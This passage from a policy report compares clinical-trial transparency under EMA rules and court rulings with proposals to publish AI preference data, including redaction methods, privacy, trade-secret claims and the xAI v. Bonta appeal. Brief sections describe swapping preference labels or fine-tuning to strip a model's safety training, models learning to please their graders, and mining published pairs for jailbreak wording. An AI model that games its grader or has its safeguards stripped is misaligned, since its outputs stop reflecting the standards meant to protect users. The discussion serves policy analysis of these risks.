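The people who had fought for the Tamiflu reports worried about losing this material. In *EMA's release of regulatory data* (2014), Jefferson wrote that the Cochrane group he worked with had received study reports in which redactions "impeded interpretation of a potential serious harms narrative". In *The release of regulatory documents under EMA policy 0070* (2015), published in The BMJ, Jefferson, Peter Doshi and the privacy researcher Khaled El Emam applied a redaction standard that some industry groups favoured to a page of patient records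 Roche had released from a Tamiflu trial. They had to remove every patient's age, sex, weight, ethnicity and dates, which left a page of black boxes. The standard would also have removed all case narratives.

The page was a mock-up of what might happen, but EMA's first-year figures partly support the warning. Sixteen of the 54 dossiers had no patient identifiers or no narratives. Companies blacked out the narratives completely in 27 of the other 38. In 11 dossiers they also redacted side effects throughout the study reports.

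Under EMA's 2023 guidance, companies should remove the identifying details from a patient narrative and keep the rest, and must justify redacting any narrative in full. Laboratory values and common side effects can usually stay, because even the patient is unlikely to know them well enough to recognise the record.

Redacted narratives are also common in reports that researchers obtain for their own analyses. *Benefits and harms of Risperidone and Paliperidone for treatment of patients* combined trials of two antipsychotic drugs. Of the 35 study reports, 29 lacked the narratives from the appendix, and three were missing whole pages or some of the outcome data. The researchers also had full individual participant data for 34 of the trials, so they could still count side effects more thoroughly than the redacted reports alone would have allowed.

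### The risk of identifying patients

Companies have a duty to protect patients' privacy. Someone who knows that a neighbour joined a trial might recognise the neighbour in the documents by age, sex and the month of a hospital stay, and learn about their other illnesses. Patients with rare diseases are easier to identify. Companies removed the narratives in full from seven of the nine dossiers on such diseases.

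A company can measure the risk of re-identification by counting how many people share the same combination of visible details. If only one patient in the relevant population is a 47-year-old woman from Malta, the company can change her age to "45–49" or her country to "southern Europe" until enough others match. EMA's guidance recommends a maximum risk of 0.09, or about a one in 11 chance that an attacker would pick the right person.

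Only four of the 54 dossiers used this method. In 34, companies judged the risk qualitatively, so they mostly deleted text without calculating whether they needed to. El Emam, Jefferson and Doshi argued that such rules of thumb encourage excessive redaction, and that measuring the risk would preserve more of the document. El Emam had a financial interest in this argument because he part-owned a company that develops anonymisation software.

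EMA received no reports of anyone re-identifying a patient in the first year, but this is weak evidence because a successful attacker might keep quiet. Branson, Good and colleagues (2020), including El Emam, tested the risk more directly by trying to identify 500 American patients from an anonymised study report on a prescription eye drop. They found six possible matches, all with low confidence, and each took about 24 hours of work. The result suggests that measured anonymisation can work well for a common condition, though a trial in a rare disease would be a harder test.

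Ordinary mistakes are a risk too. In 2017 a company sent EMA a file with redactions that readers could see through. A member of the public noticed the day after publication, and EMA took the documents down within hours. EMA judged the risk to patients negligible, but only because of what that file contained.

### Redacting one preference record

Suppose a user tells an assistant that she is a night nurse, names her hospital, and says that her brother has bipolar disorder and refuses to take his lithium. She asks how much she can crush into his food. Answer A gives an amount and explains how to hide the taste. Answer B declines to help her medicate him secretly, warns that too much lithium is poisonous, and suggests calling his doctor.

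A rater strongly prefers B and writes, "A could kill him. My mother took lithium and needed regular blood tests." The record also contains the rater's name, her profile (a 58-year-old Filipino woman living in Norway), the vendor that employed her, and the version of the annotator guidelines she used. The table shows one reasonable way to redact this invented record.

| Field | Treatment | What an auditor loses |
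|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | Change the hospital's name to "a hospital" and keep the rest | Little |
| Answer A | Replace the dose and the method of hiding it with a label that describes the missing text | The means to check how dangerous the answer was, or to retrain a model on the exact words |
| Answer B | Keep, but remove any repetition of the hospital's name | Little |
| Choice and strength | Keep | Nothing |
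| Written reason | Keep the first sentence and replace the second with "family experience" | Some detail about what influenced the rater |
| Rater's name | Replace with a random code, the same throughout the dataset | The chance to contact the rater |
| Rater's profile | Woman, 50–64, born in South-East Asia, living in Europe | Comparisons between narrower groups |
| Vendor's name | Replace with a code if the vendor has a valid claim to confidentiality | The link to the vendor's work for other developers |
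| Guidelines version | Keep | Nothing |

Deleting whole fields would be simpler, but an auditor would lose much more information. Without the rater codes, an auditor couldn't tell whether 10,000 choices came from 1,000 people or from ten, or find the single malicious rater that Casper and colleagues worried about. Without the profiles, an auditor couldn't tell whose judgments the model learned from. Without the vendor codes, an auditor would miss differences like the one Wang and colleagues saw between raters from Scale AI and raters from Translated.

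The rejected answer is the hardest field to redact. If the developer deleted Answer A, the record would show only that a rater approved of a refusal. An auditor checking whether training had made the model too cautious would need to know what the rater rejected. Replacing the answer with a label such as "specific dose of a toxic drug" would preserve most of that information, but the auditor would have to trust the developer's description.

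Deciding how much to redact about the user's job also requires judgment. A colleague might recognise a night nurse whose brother has bipolar disorder even if the hospital's name is removed. Changing "night nurse" to "health worker" would reduce that risk and still show that the user claimed medical knowledge, which may have affected both answers.

Developers could borrow EMA's practice of labelling each deletion with its reason, using separate labels for privacy, commercial secrets and hazardous content. If they had to withhold a whole record, they could still publish its number, its subject and the reason for withholding it. An auditor could then calculate what share of the records on, say, politics or medicine was missing.

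### Privacy in a whole dataset

Hundreds of thousands of records are too many to edit carefully by hand. If 5% of 200,000 prompts contained an identifying detail and software caught 99% of those, it would still miss 100. Trial reports are long, but they follow a standard format with known fields for age, sex and dates, while a prompt can contain any kind of information.

Removing names is often not enough to keep people from being identified. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with a number in place of each user's name. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified one user, a widow in Georgia, from her searches. A long conversation with an assistant can reveal at least as much as a list of searches.

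The safest approach is for developers to plan for publication before they collect the data. Raters or hired writers can compose the prompts, as raters did for part of InstructGPT's data, and users can consent to publication before they take part. But prompts written for publication may differ from what people ask in private, so the published set might not represent the data that shaped the model.

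For raters, a developer can use a threshold like EMA's and publish a profile only if at least ten others share it. Even a large workforce can include groups smaller than that. Nvidia had an average of about 83 raters per country or region, but some countries may have had only one or two. Merging small countries into regions protects those raters but prevents an auditor from studying them separately. The developer could also publish tables of choices by group instead of individual profiles, but then outsiders could study only the groups the developer had chosen.

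An AI model could also rewrite each prompt as the same kind of question about different people. This can remove unusual phrasing as well as names. But the rater judged the original text and might have chosen differently after reading the new version. A developer could have new raters judge a sample of the rewritten pairs and report how often their choices differed from the original ones.

Raters may also want to hide their choices, for instance on abortion or their country's government. A developer can protect them by randomly reversing some of the labels. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what published data reveal about any one person, describes the protection with a number $\varepsilon$. The developer keeps each true label with probability

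$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and reverses it otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 1$, about 73% of labels stay the same, so a rater can plausibly deny any single choice. If 70% of raters really preferred the first answer, the published share would be about $0.73 \times 0.70 + 0.27 \times 0.30$, or 59%. An auditor who knows $p$ can work backwards to 70%, but needs more than five times as many records to estimate it with the same precision.

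Randomly reversing some of the raters' choices doesn't protect the user, whose private details are in the prompt. It also protects raters less as they label more pairs, because the reversals average out and reveal their general leanings. It would suit a survey in which many raters each make a few choices better than the work of 40 contractors who labelled thousands of pairs. For the most sensitive records, a developer could let approved researchers study the originals in a secure setting.

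### Harmful answers and reversed labels

To teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, developers often show raters one answer that complies and one that refuses. The rejected half of a safety dataset can therefore contain instructions for crime or self-harm. Someone could also swap the labels and train a model to prefer the harmful answers. Removing the hazardous details, as in the lithium example, helps keep dangerous instructions out of the published data, but it only partly protects against swapped labels, since a model could still learn to comply.

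Anthropic took these risks when it released HH-RLHF in 2022. Its notes on the dataset warn that training an assistant to imitate the conversations would probably produce a harmful model. The company has still left the data public for more than four years, which suggests that it hasn't seen harm serious enough to withdraw it. Harm could have gone unnoticed, though, because someone who trained a harmful model in private would have no reason to announce it.

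People can also misuse ordinary public pairs, for instance by selecting those that give a model a hidden trait, as in the datasets that Ye and colleagues listed. But a person who wants to remove a model's safeguards hardly needs a large preference dataset. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples. Publishing another set of ordinary safety pairs would therefore do little to help such a person.

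The argument is weaker for new data on specialised dangers. The answers in HH-RLHF came from models with far less knowledge than current ones, so its safe record is weak evidence about the risk of publishing a 2026 model's rejected answers on biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers have good reason to withhold those answers in full. That reason does not apply to pairs about politics, family disputes or flattery, which are more useful for learning what values a model acquired.

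### Learning to please the grader

Developers can also object that publication would help models and users satisfy the grader without meeting the standard the grader is meant to apply. Published pairs would end up in the web text that later models train on. A model might learn that raters favour certain phrases or a cautious tone, and use them even when they don't improve the answer.

Models already learn about graders without any publication, because they can pick up what a grader rewards from the scores they receive in reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about its graders in some training episodes, although Anthropic had not released the preference data used to train it. Keeping the data secret therefore doesn't fully prevent the problem, but publishing it could make the problem worse, especially if the release included the exact instructions of an AI judge still in use.

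Delaying publication would reduce this risk, because the pairs behind a retired model version reveal less about the current grader. Trial regulators have allowed delays for commercial reasons. As of January 2023, according to Sharma and colleagues, sponsors could ask to postpone publication of a protocol on the EU portal for up to seven years after an early-stage trial ended. Developers replace AI models so quickly that a delay of several months might be enough, whereas seven years would make the data useless for holding a developer to account. Developers could also put a distinctive string of characters in every file so that other companies can exclude it from training, though this works only if those companies cooperate.

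Users could study the pairs to find wording that gets a dangerous request past a model's safeguards. Annotator guidelines could help even more, because they state where the boundaries are. This is a reason to withhold the detailed rules on weapons or hacking, but a poor reason to withhold the rest, since testers can already find many weaknesses by questioning the model, as Murray and colleagues did with SURF.

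### California's redaction clause

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains a redaction rule for AI developers. The law requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, and it requires reports on new models, but it does not require preference data. In the documents the law covers, a developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

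| | EMA's Policy 0070 | EU Clinical Trials Regulation | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses commercial redactions | Company proposes, EMA decides | Sponsor | Developer |
| Does an agency receive the full text? | Yes | Yes | Not routinely |
| Public explanation | Label on each redaction, and a report on anonymisation | Varies | Description and justification, where possible |

The California law is better than EMA's policy in one respect, because it requires a public justification of commercial redactions, while EMA keeps its completed justification tables private. It is also useful that the law requires developers to keep the originals, which the state's attorney general could examine in a later dispute. But no official compares the redacted version with the original before publication. EMA refused three quarters of the commercial redactions that companies proposed, even though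 they knew its staff would read every one.

If lawmakers applied the SB 53 clause to preference data unchanged, a developer could describe thousands of deletions with the words "trade secret" or "public safety", and readers could not tell whether a deletion hid the lithium dose or an embarrassing instruction to raters. An agency could prevent this without reading every record by comparing a random sample of the redactions with the originals and publishing the share it found unjustified.

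## Commercial confidentiality claims in both fields

An agency that checks redactions needs a test for what a company may keep from its rivals, and courts have developed such tests for clinical study reports. In Europe, a company must explain how releasing a particular passage would harm it, while American judges have accepted broader grounds for secrecy. For AI training data, the main case is still under appeal and concerns only short public summaries.

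### What rivals could learn from a study report

Drug companies argued that a study report would show competitors how to win approval. A firm developing a drug for the same disease could see which measurements had detected a benefit, how the first company chose the dose and accounted for dropouts in its analysis, and which parts of the design regulators had criticised. It could then avoid failed approaches and plan a shorter or smaller trial. Companies also feared that a manufacturer in a country with weak legal protection would submit the published report as evidence for its own copy of the drug.

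Competitors did want the reports, and made some of the requests to EMA that were at issue in the first big court cases. But much of the content was already available in journal articles, trial registries and regulators' published assessments, and a competitor with a different drug would still have to run its own trials. When the European Ombudsman inspected the reports on two anti-obesity drugs that EMA had refused to release, he found no commercially confidential information in them.

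### European courts ask for specific harm

In early 2013 the drug companies AbbVie and InterMune asked the EU's General Court to stop EMA from releasing their study reports to people who had requested them. AbbVie's reports covered Humira, a treatment for arthritis and bowel disease that was one of the world's best-selling drugs. InterMune's reports covered Esbriet, which treats scarring of the lungs.

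Such cases take years, so both companies asked the court to block release in the meantime. They had to show an arguable case and that release would cause them serious and irreparable harm. The court's president granted their requests in April 2013, because nobody can make a published document secret again. In November the vice-president of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned both orders. He ruled that a claimed violation of a company's fundamental rights did not by itself prove irreparable harm. AbbVie withdrew its case in April 2014 after EMA accepted some redactions, and InterMune's case also ended without a final judgment.

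The Court of Justice settled the main question in January 2020, in two cases that companies had brought against EMA. PTC Therapeutics wanted EMA to withhold a whole study report on Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. EMA had already agreed to remove some details, including batch numbers, laboratory methods and PTC's discussions with FDA. MSD Animal Health objected to the release of toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs.

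Both companies wanted the court to presume that such reports were confidential as a whole. EU courts let institutions presume this for some files, such as those from merger investigations, and refuse access without examining each document. Advocate General Hogan, who advised the court, recommended accepting the companies' argument, but the judges rejected it.

Under the EU's 2001 regulation on access to documents, an agency must withhold a document if its release would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. The court ruled that a company that objects must identify the sensitive passages and explain how releasing them would harm it. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable, not just hypothetical. The company doesn't have to prove how much money it would lose, but a general warning that competitors might misuse the report isn't enough.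 PTC and MSD lost because they had mostly argued that their reports were confidential as a whole.

If the EU's AI Office held an AI developer's annotator guidelines as ordinary regulatory documents, the developer would have to meet the same standard to keep them secret. But if the office had obtained them during an investigation, it might be able to refuse access to all of them by relying on a presumption like the one for merger files.

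### Canada and the United States reach opposite results

Peter Doshi, one of the researchers who had fought for the Tamiflu reports, asked Health Canada for study reports on two flu drugs and three vaccines against human papillomavirus. Vanessa's Law, passed in 2014, let the agency give confidential business information to people working to protect public health. Information meets the law's definition only if disclosing it is liable to cause the company a material loss or its competitors a material gain.

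Health Canada agreed to share the reports if Doshi promised to use them only for non-commercial purposes and keep them confidential. He accepted the first condition but refused the second, which would have prevented him from publishing the evidence for his conclusions. In *Doshi v. Canada* (2018), the Federal Court found the agency's decision unreasonable because Parliament had wanted the law to make trials more open, and the agency had imposed confidentiality as a blanket policy. The judge ordered Health Canada to release the reports without the confidentiality condition. Because the dispute was about that condition, the court never tested the companies' predictions of commercial harm.

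In the United States, the journalist Charles Seife used the Freedom of Information Act to request the FDA's files on Exondys 51, another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA had approved it in 2016 after a bitter internal dispute over whether it worked. The agency released many pages but withheld passages on how the manufacturer, Sarepta, had designed and run its trials. A federal appeals court upheld those redactions in *Seife v. FDA* (2022).

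The act exempts confidential commercial information from release. Courts long required proof that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 2019. Information now counts as confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private, though the court left open whether the government must also have promised secrecy. Under a 2016 amendment, the agency must also reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. In Seife's case, the judges decided that the protected interests were the company's own commercial ones. They accepted statements from FDA and Sarepta that competitors working on similar drugs could use the details. Unlike EU law, the exemption doesn't require judges to weigh the public benefit of disclosure.

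PTC and Sarepta both tried to keep reports on drugs for the same disease confidential, and only Sarepta succeeded. The outcomes differed less than they appear to, since EMA had already removed some of PTC's technical details. The agencies' positions also matter, because EMA wanted to release its documents, FDA wanted to withhold its own, and the judges upheld the agency's decision in both cases.

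A developer could easily meet the first part of the American test, because most developers keep their preference data private. To meet the second part, it would need a plausible account of foreseeable harm, which it could probably give for recent preference pairs.

### Did release damage the companies?

The courts in these cases were judging predictions that releasing documents would cause harm. Later sales are only rough evidence of whether those predictions were right. Humira's annual sales rose from about $12.5 billion in 2014, when AbbVie settled with EMA, to more than $21 billion in 2022. They fell sharply only after cheaper versions reached the American market in 2023. Bravecto's sales were still more than $1 billion in 2024.

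These figures don't prove that the releases were harmless, because patents protected the products, EMA redacted some of the reports, and nobody knows what the companies would have earned without the releases. Companies that propose redactions have a strong incentive to cite any competitor that profited from an earlier release, but EMA refused most of their early proposals. In 2013, GlaxoSmithKline promised to publish its own study reports. It probably wouldn't have done so if it had expected competitors to gain much.

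Companies can also lose money when outsiders discover that a product is worse than people thought. Sales of GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug rosiglitazone fell after researchers linked it to heart attacks. That loss did not come from competitors copying the drug, and preventing such losses is not a good reason for confidentiality. The same distinction applies to AI. The leak of Meta's chatbot standards embarrassed the company, but the passages on children contained nothing a competitor would want to copy.

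### What preference data cost, and what the contracts forbid

Developers' first argument for secrecy is the cost of the data. At Lambert's price of one to ten dollars for each human label, 200,000 comparisons would cost between $200,000 and $2 million. A large developer could easily pay that, so using someone else's comparisons would save a competitor of similar size little, though the saving would matter more to a smaller company. Developers' total spending is much higher than the price of one dataset. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Google had planned to pay Scale AI about $200 million that year for human-labelled data of all kinds.

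If competitors could use each new dataset for free, developers would have less reason to pay for careful judgments and might rely more on cheap AI labels. Publication could therefore make preference data worse. The size of this effect is unknown, but it is a better argument for confidentiality than cost alone, because information is not secret just because a developer paid for it.

Contracts are another obstacle, because a developer that voluntarily released old labels in breach of its vendor's terms could be sued. But a contract doesn't override a legal duty to disclose, and confidentiality agreements commonly make an exception for disclosures that the law requires. Lawmakers could also avoid most disputes by covering only data bought after a fixed date, which would give both sides time to change their terms. Preference pairs reveal little about vendors' own secrets, such as how they recruit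 and test raters.

Developers worry about what vendors know. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, Reuters reported that Google planned to take its business elsewhere and that Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities. Yet Business Insider found that month that Scale had kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. That could weaken a trade secret claim in court, since the owner of a trade secret must take reasonable steps to protect it.

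### How much a competitor could copy

The developers' most serious argument is that a competitor could use the data to copy a model's behaviour. With a full set of preference pairs, the competitor could train its own reward model or apply DPO to its own assistant. The prompts would also show which weaknesses the first developer was trying to fix, and the guidelines would show how it defined a good answer.

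But competitors can already learn a good deal from a model's answers. In 2023, academics built the public dataset UltraFeedback by having OpenAI's GPT-4 score several answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. Other researchers used the dataset to train a small open model, Zephyr, with direct preference optimization (DPO). They in effect obtained GPT-4's judgments without seeing any of the preference data used to train GPT-4.

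Developers prohibit competitors from doing this but struggle to stop them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also said DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, effectively using it as a reward model.

Publishing the preference pairs would still help a competitor. The competitor would no longer need to create fake accounts or pay for millions of answers, and it would get human judgments on questions where AI judges are unreliable. But pairs are most useful for training the model that wrote the answers, and a competitor's model makes different mistakes.

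The possible gain differs greatly between the layers of preference data. The ratings in the table are rough judgments and not legal findings.

| Layer | What a competitor could gain | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that the data exist | Almost nothing, since the methods are well known | Very weak |
| Summary statistics | A rough idea of priorities, such as coding or safety | Weak if the figures are broad |
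| Annotator guidelines | Definitions of a good answer, and rules for hard cases | Moderate, but weak where they repeat a published specification |
| Small sample of pairs | Examples of how raters apply the guidelines | Moderate |
| All the pairs | Training data ready for use | Strong for current data, weaker with age |
| Reward model | An automatic judge ready for use | Strong |

Publishing the first two layers would reveal something about how a model was trained while giving competitors very little. California's law requires information at roughly this level, and xAI went to court to avoid providing it.

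### xAI's case against California

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. AB 2013, the state's law on training data summaries, took effect three days later. xAI posted a short disclosure on 30 December that it said contained no trade secrets, but it feared that the state would demand more. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it until the case was decided.

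*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of xAI's datasets and in its methods for cleaning them. The motion argues that every developer might think of using court websites for legal data, but fewer might use the legal site Justia, and one that did could train a better model. It argues that if that developer had to name the source, its competitors would get the same data. The motion also says xAI protects its datasets with confidentiality agreements, security alerts, and access limited by role and time.

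xAI's trade secret claim rests on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. xAI argued that a trade secret is property because its owner can exclude others from it, and that compulsory publication destroys this right completely. As a fallback, it argued that the law failed a looser test that weighs the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic damage and the character of the government's action. xAI had begun developing models in 2023, before legislators introduced the bill, yet the law covers systems released since the start of 2022.

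The second claim is that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing xAI to speak. The company wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. It said the law favours some viewpoints because systems for security, aviation and defence are exempt. It also said legislators wanted to influence what models say by exposing "biased" data. The third claim is that the law is too vague, because it doesn't define "dataset" or how much detail a "high-level" summary needs.

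xAI also argued that consumers care about how a model performs and would learn nothing useful from these summaries, so that only competitors would benefit. This resembles the argument that outsiders should test the finished model. It has some force against a list of data sources, but less against information about raters and guidelines, which can help people decide what to test for.

### Why the judge refused an injunction

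On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. He first ruled that xAI could sue, because it had only partly complied with the law and the state had not ruled out enforcing it against the company (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026).

Bernal found xAI's trade secret claims too general. xAI had conceded that many developers use overlapping datasets, and it had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes the judge's remark that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets", so xAI can try again with specific evidence. Bernal applied different law from the EU judges in the PTC case, but both companies failed for much the same reason.

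The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which governments have more freedom to regulate, because they give customers information about a product they might use. He applied an intermediate test, under which a law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. In PPC Land's summary, he thought it "strained credulity" to say that no consumer could use information about training data. But he had too little evidence to decide whether the law required more than necessary. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, which is less than the likelihood an injunction requires.

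On the vagueness claim, Bernal noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. He again found the record insufficient to rule in xAI's favour.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, had pointed out a further weakness before the ruling. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries. If California accepts those, xAI would have to explain why it could not write something equally general without revealing secrets. The state can therefore defend the law most easily by accepting summaries that give the public very little information.

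### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Several groups filed briefs on California's side in July. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the law to an ingredient label and stressed that it "does not require developers to produce the datasets". The group also argued that xAI had never specified the burden it complained of, and had stayed in business after posting its disclosure.

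The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief in which the institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, also supported the state. The institute wants courts to apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports a third brief, in which two AI policy organisations and a group of researchers argued that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data.

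The judges' choice of legal test could matter more than whether xAI wins. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad ruling that applies strict scrutiny could threaten other disclosure laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Even the intermediate test would give companies stronger grounds to sue than the lenient one that California and its supporters want. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other laws.

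The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to block enforcement for now, and Bernal has paused the main case until it rules. Developers must still comply with the law in the meantime.

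The case concerns high-level summaries, so it will not settle whether a state could require developers to publish full datasets. If California wins, judges could still treat preference pairs differently, and a narrow win for xAI might have little bearing on them. xAI told the court that fine-tuning relies on smaller, higher-quality datasets that need more human work. A developer could more easily show that such data are distinctive, so its trade secret claim would be stronger than the one Bernal rejected.

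Annotator guidelines raise a separate free speech problem. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required social media companies to report on their content moderation policies. A developer could argue that its instructions to raters on politics or religion are similar to those policies because they record its editorial judgments. A state would probably find it easier to defend a duty to publish neutral facts, such as the number of raters and how the developer chose them.

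A 1984 Supreme Court case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, suggests how lawmakers could reduce the trade secret problem. Monsanto had given the government safety data on its pesticides. The court held that trade secrets can be property, but that Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after a 1978 law made clear that the government might disclose it. By the same logic, a law that required disclosure only of preference data collected after it passed would be safer than one that also covered data from the previous several years. The comparison is imperfect because Monsanto submitted its data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, and AI developers need no such permission.

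### What protects the owner after disclosure

A drug company keeps legal protections against copying after its study report becomes public. A patent generally lasts 20 years from the date of application and stops others from selling the drug, however much they know about it. Separately, data exclusivity stops competitors, for a fixed period, from getting approval for a copy by relying on the original company's trials. The EU has traditionally given new medicines eight years of this protection, plus two more before copies can go on sale. The United States gives five years to most new chemical drugs and twelve to biological ones.

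EMA also requires people who read its published reports to agree by contract not to use them to seek approval for a medicine. That agreement is hard to enforce against a company in a distant country, so the concern about foreign copies has some basis. In the main markets, though, a competitor can read the whole report but can't use it to get a copy approved.

Preference data have no equivalent protection. A patent might cover a new way of collecting or using judgments, but not the judgments themselves. Copyright might cover the prompts and the raters' written reasons, but probably not a choice between two answers. American copyright law also does not protect text that an AI model wrote without human authorship. The EU has a separate 15-year right for databases that required substantial investment, but in 2004 the Court of Justice ruled that only investment in obtaining, checking or presenting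 existing data counts, not investment in creating data. A developer that pays people to make new judgments may therefore not qualify.

Trade secret law protects the data only while they remain secret, and even then the owner has to prove that a competitor took them. A judge dismissed a separate suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining secrets through former xAI employees, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. xAI has appealed, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

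A developer could publish its preference pairs under a licence that forbids competitors from training on them, but violations are difficult to detect when competitors keep their own training data private. Delaying publication is a more practical substitute for data exclusivity, because it gives the developer a period of sole use that no one has to enforce. A one-year delay might protect most of a developer's advantage, but outsiders would see the data only after millions of people had used the model.

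Lawmakers could instead require competitors to pay for the data they use. American pesticide law gives a company ten years of exclusive use of its safety data on a new ingredient, and for some years afterwards competitors that rely on the data must compensate the company. Both this scheme and data exclusivity for drugs work because a competitor needs a regulator's approval and must show which evidence supports its application, whereas an AI developer can train on someone else's preference data without seeking anyone's approval.

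## What outsiders found in full trial records

Researchers who obtained fuller records of clinical trials have several times reached less favourable conclusions than the published articles did. The best-known cases concern the flu drug Tamiflu, the antidepressants paroxetine and reboxetine, and a bone-growth protein used in spinal surgery. The kind of data researchers needed varied by case. They mostly got it through lawsuits, public pressure or a company's consent, and seldom through a general duty to publish.

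### Antidepressant trials missing from the journals

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Turner and colleagues compared what FDA knew about 12 antidepressants with what doctors could read. FDA's files cover the trials a company runs to win approval, whether or not a journal publishes them. The agency's reviewers judge each trial on the main outcome named in its protocol. The team found FDA's reviews of the four newer drugs on the agency's website. For the eight older drugs, they used copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

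FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published, 11 were published as if positive, and only three were published as negative. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals. Their average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA's files. Every drug still beat placebo in the complete data, so the bias exaggerated a real effect. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or editors had rejected them.

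This comparison required a complete list of trials and the main result of each, which is roughly what registration and summary results provide. The team didn't need individual patient records.

Similar disputes still occur. In *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* (November 2026), Kennedy argues that the FDA judged the key trial of Auvelity, a newer antidepressant, to be negative, although a leading psychiatry journal had published it as clearly positive. He says he spent more than 200 hours on FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings about the drug.

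### Reboxetine

The German institute IQWiG assesses whether medicines benefit patients, and its findings help determine what public health insurance pays for. When it assessed reboxetine, an antidepressant Pfizer sold in Europe, it asked the company for the study reports and a list of all its trials, but Pfizer did not provide everything. In June 2009 IQWiG published a preliminary verdict that it could not establish any benefit because Pfizer was withholding data. Pfizer then supplied most of the missing reports.

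*Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding and colleagues at IQWiG, 2010) analysed 13 trials with 4,098 patients and found that data on 74% of those patients had never been published. Across all the trials, reboxetine was not statistically significantly better than placebo, and it was worse than the most common type of antidepressant. The published trials overstated its benefit over placebo by up to 115%.

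German public insurers stopped paying for reboxetine in 2011. Britain's medicines regulator reviewed the drug that year and decided that its benefits still outweighed its risks, so it stayed on sale. The FDA had never approved it.

IQWiG got Pfizer's reports on reboxetine because a bad verdict could cost the company its German sales, even though IQWiG had no power to ban the drug or publish the files itself. Governments also buy AI services, and a large public buyer could ask for annotator guidelines or a sample of preference pairs before signing a contract. This would work only if the buyer were willing to reject a developer that refused.

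### Tamiflu

Governments spent heavily on stockpiles of Tamiflu (oseltamivir) in the 2000s, partly because they expected it to keep people out of hospital during a pandemic. Much of the evidence came from a 2003 article that pooled ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche, and reported that treatment cut hospital admissions by more than half. Cochrane's reviewers relied on the article until 2009, when a Japanese doctor pointed out that eight of the ten trials had never been published in full.

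Roche refused to give the reviewers the full study reports. According to the BMJ, Roche's reasons included that Cochrane had not signed a confidentiality agreement, that another team was starting a similar analysis, and that the company had already released 3,200 pages. The reviewers replied that those pages were only a fraction of the full reports.

The reviewers turned to EMA, which had just begun to release documents on request. *Clinical Trials in the European Union* (Santos Quintano and Bruckner, 2019) reports that in 2011 the agency granted their request in full. But EMA's copies were incomplete. Roche handed over its reports in 2013, after a long public campaign.

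Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) based their review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, on 107 study reports instead of journal articles. The reports covered Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza, and came from EMA and the two manufacturers. The Tamiflu part of the review covered 20 trials with 9,623 participants.

| Outcome | What the review found for Tamiflu |
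|---|---|
| Time until adults' symptoms eased | Fell from 7 days to 6.3 |
| Adults' hospital admissions | No significant effect |
| Pneumonia that nobody had verified | One fewer case per 100 people treated |
| Adults' nausea | One extra case per 28 people treated |
| Adults' vomiting | One extra case per 22 people treated |
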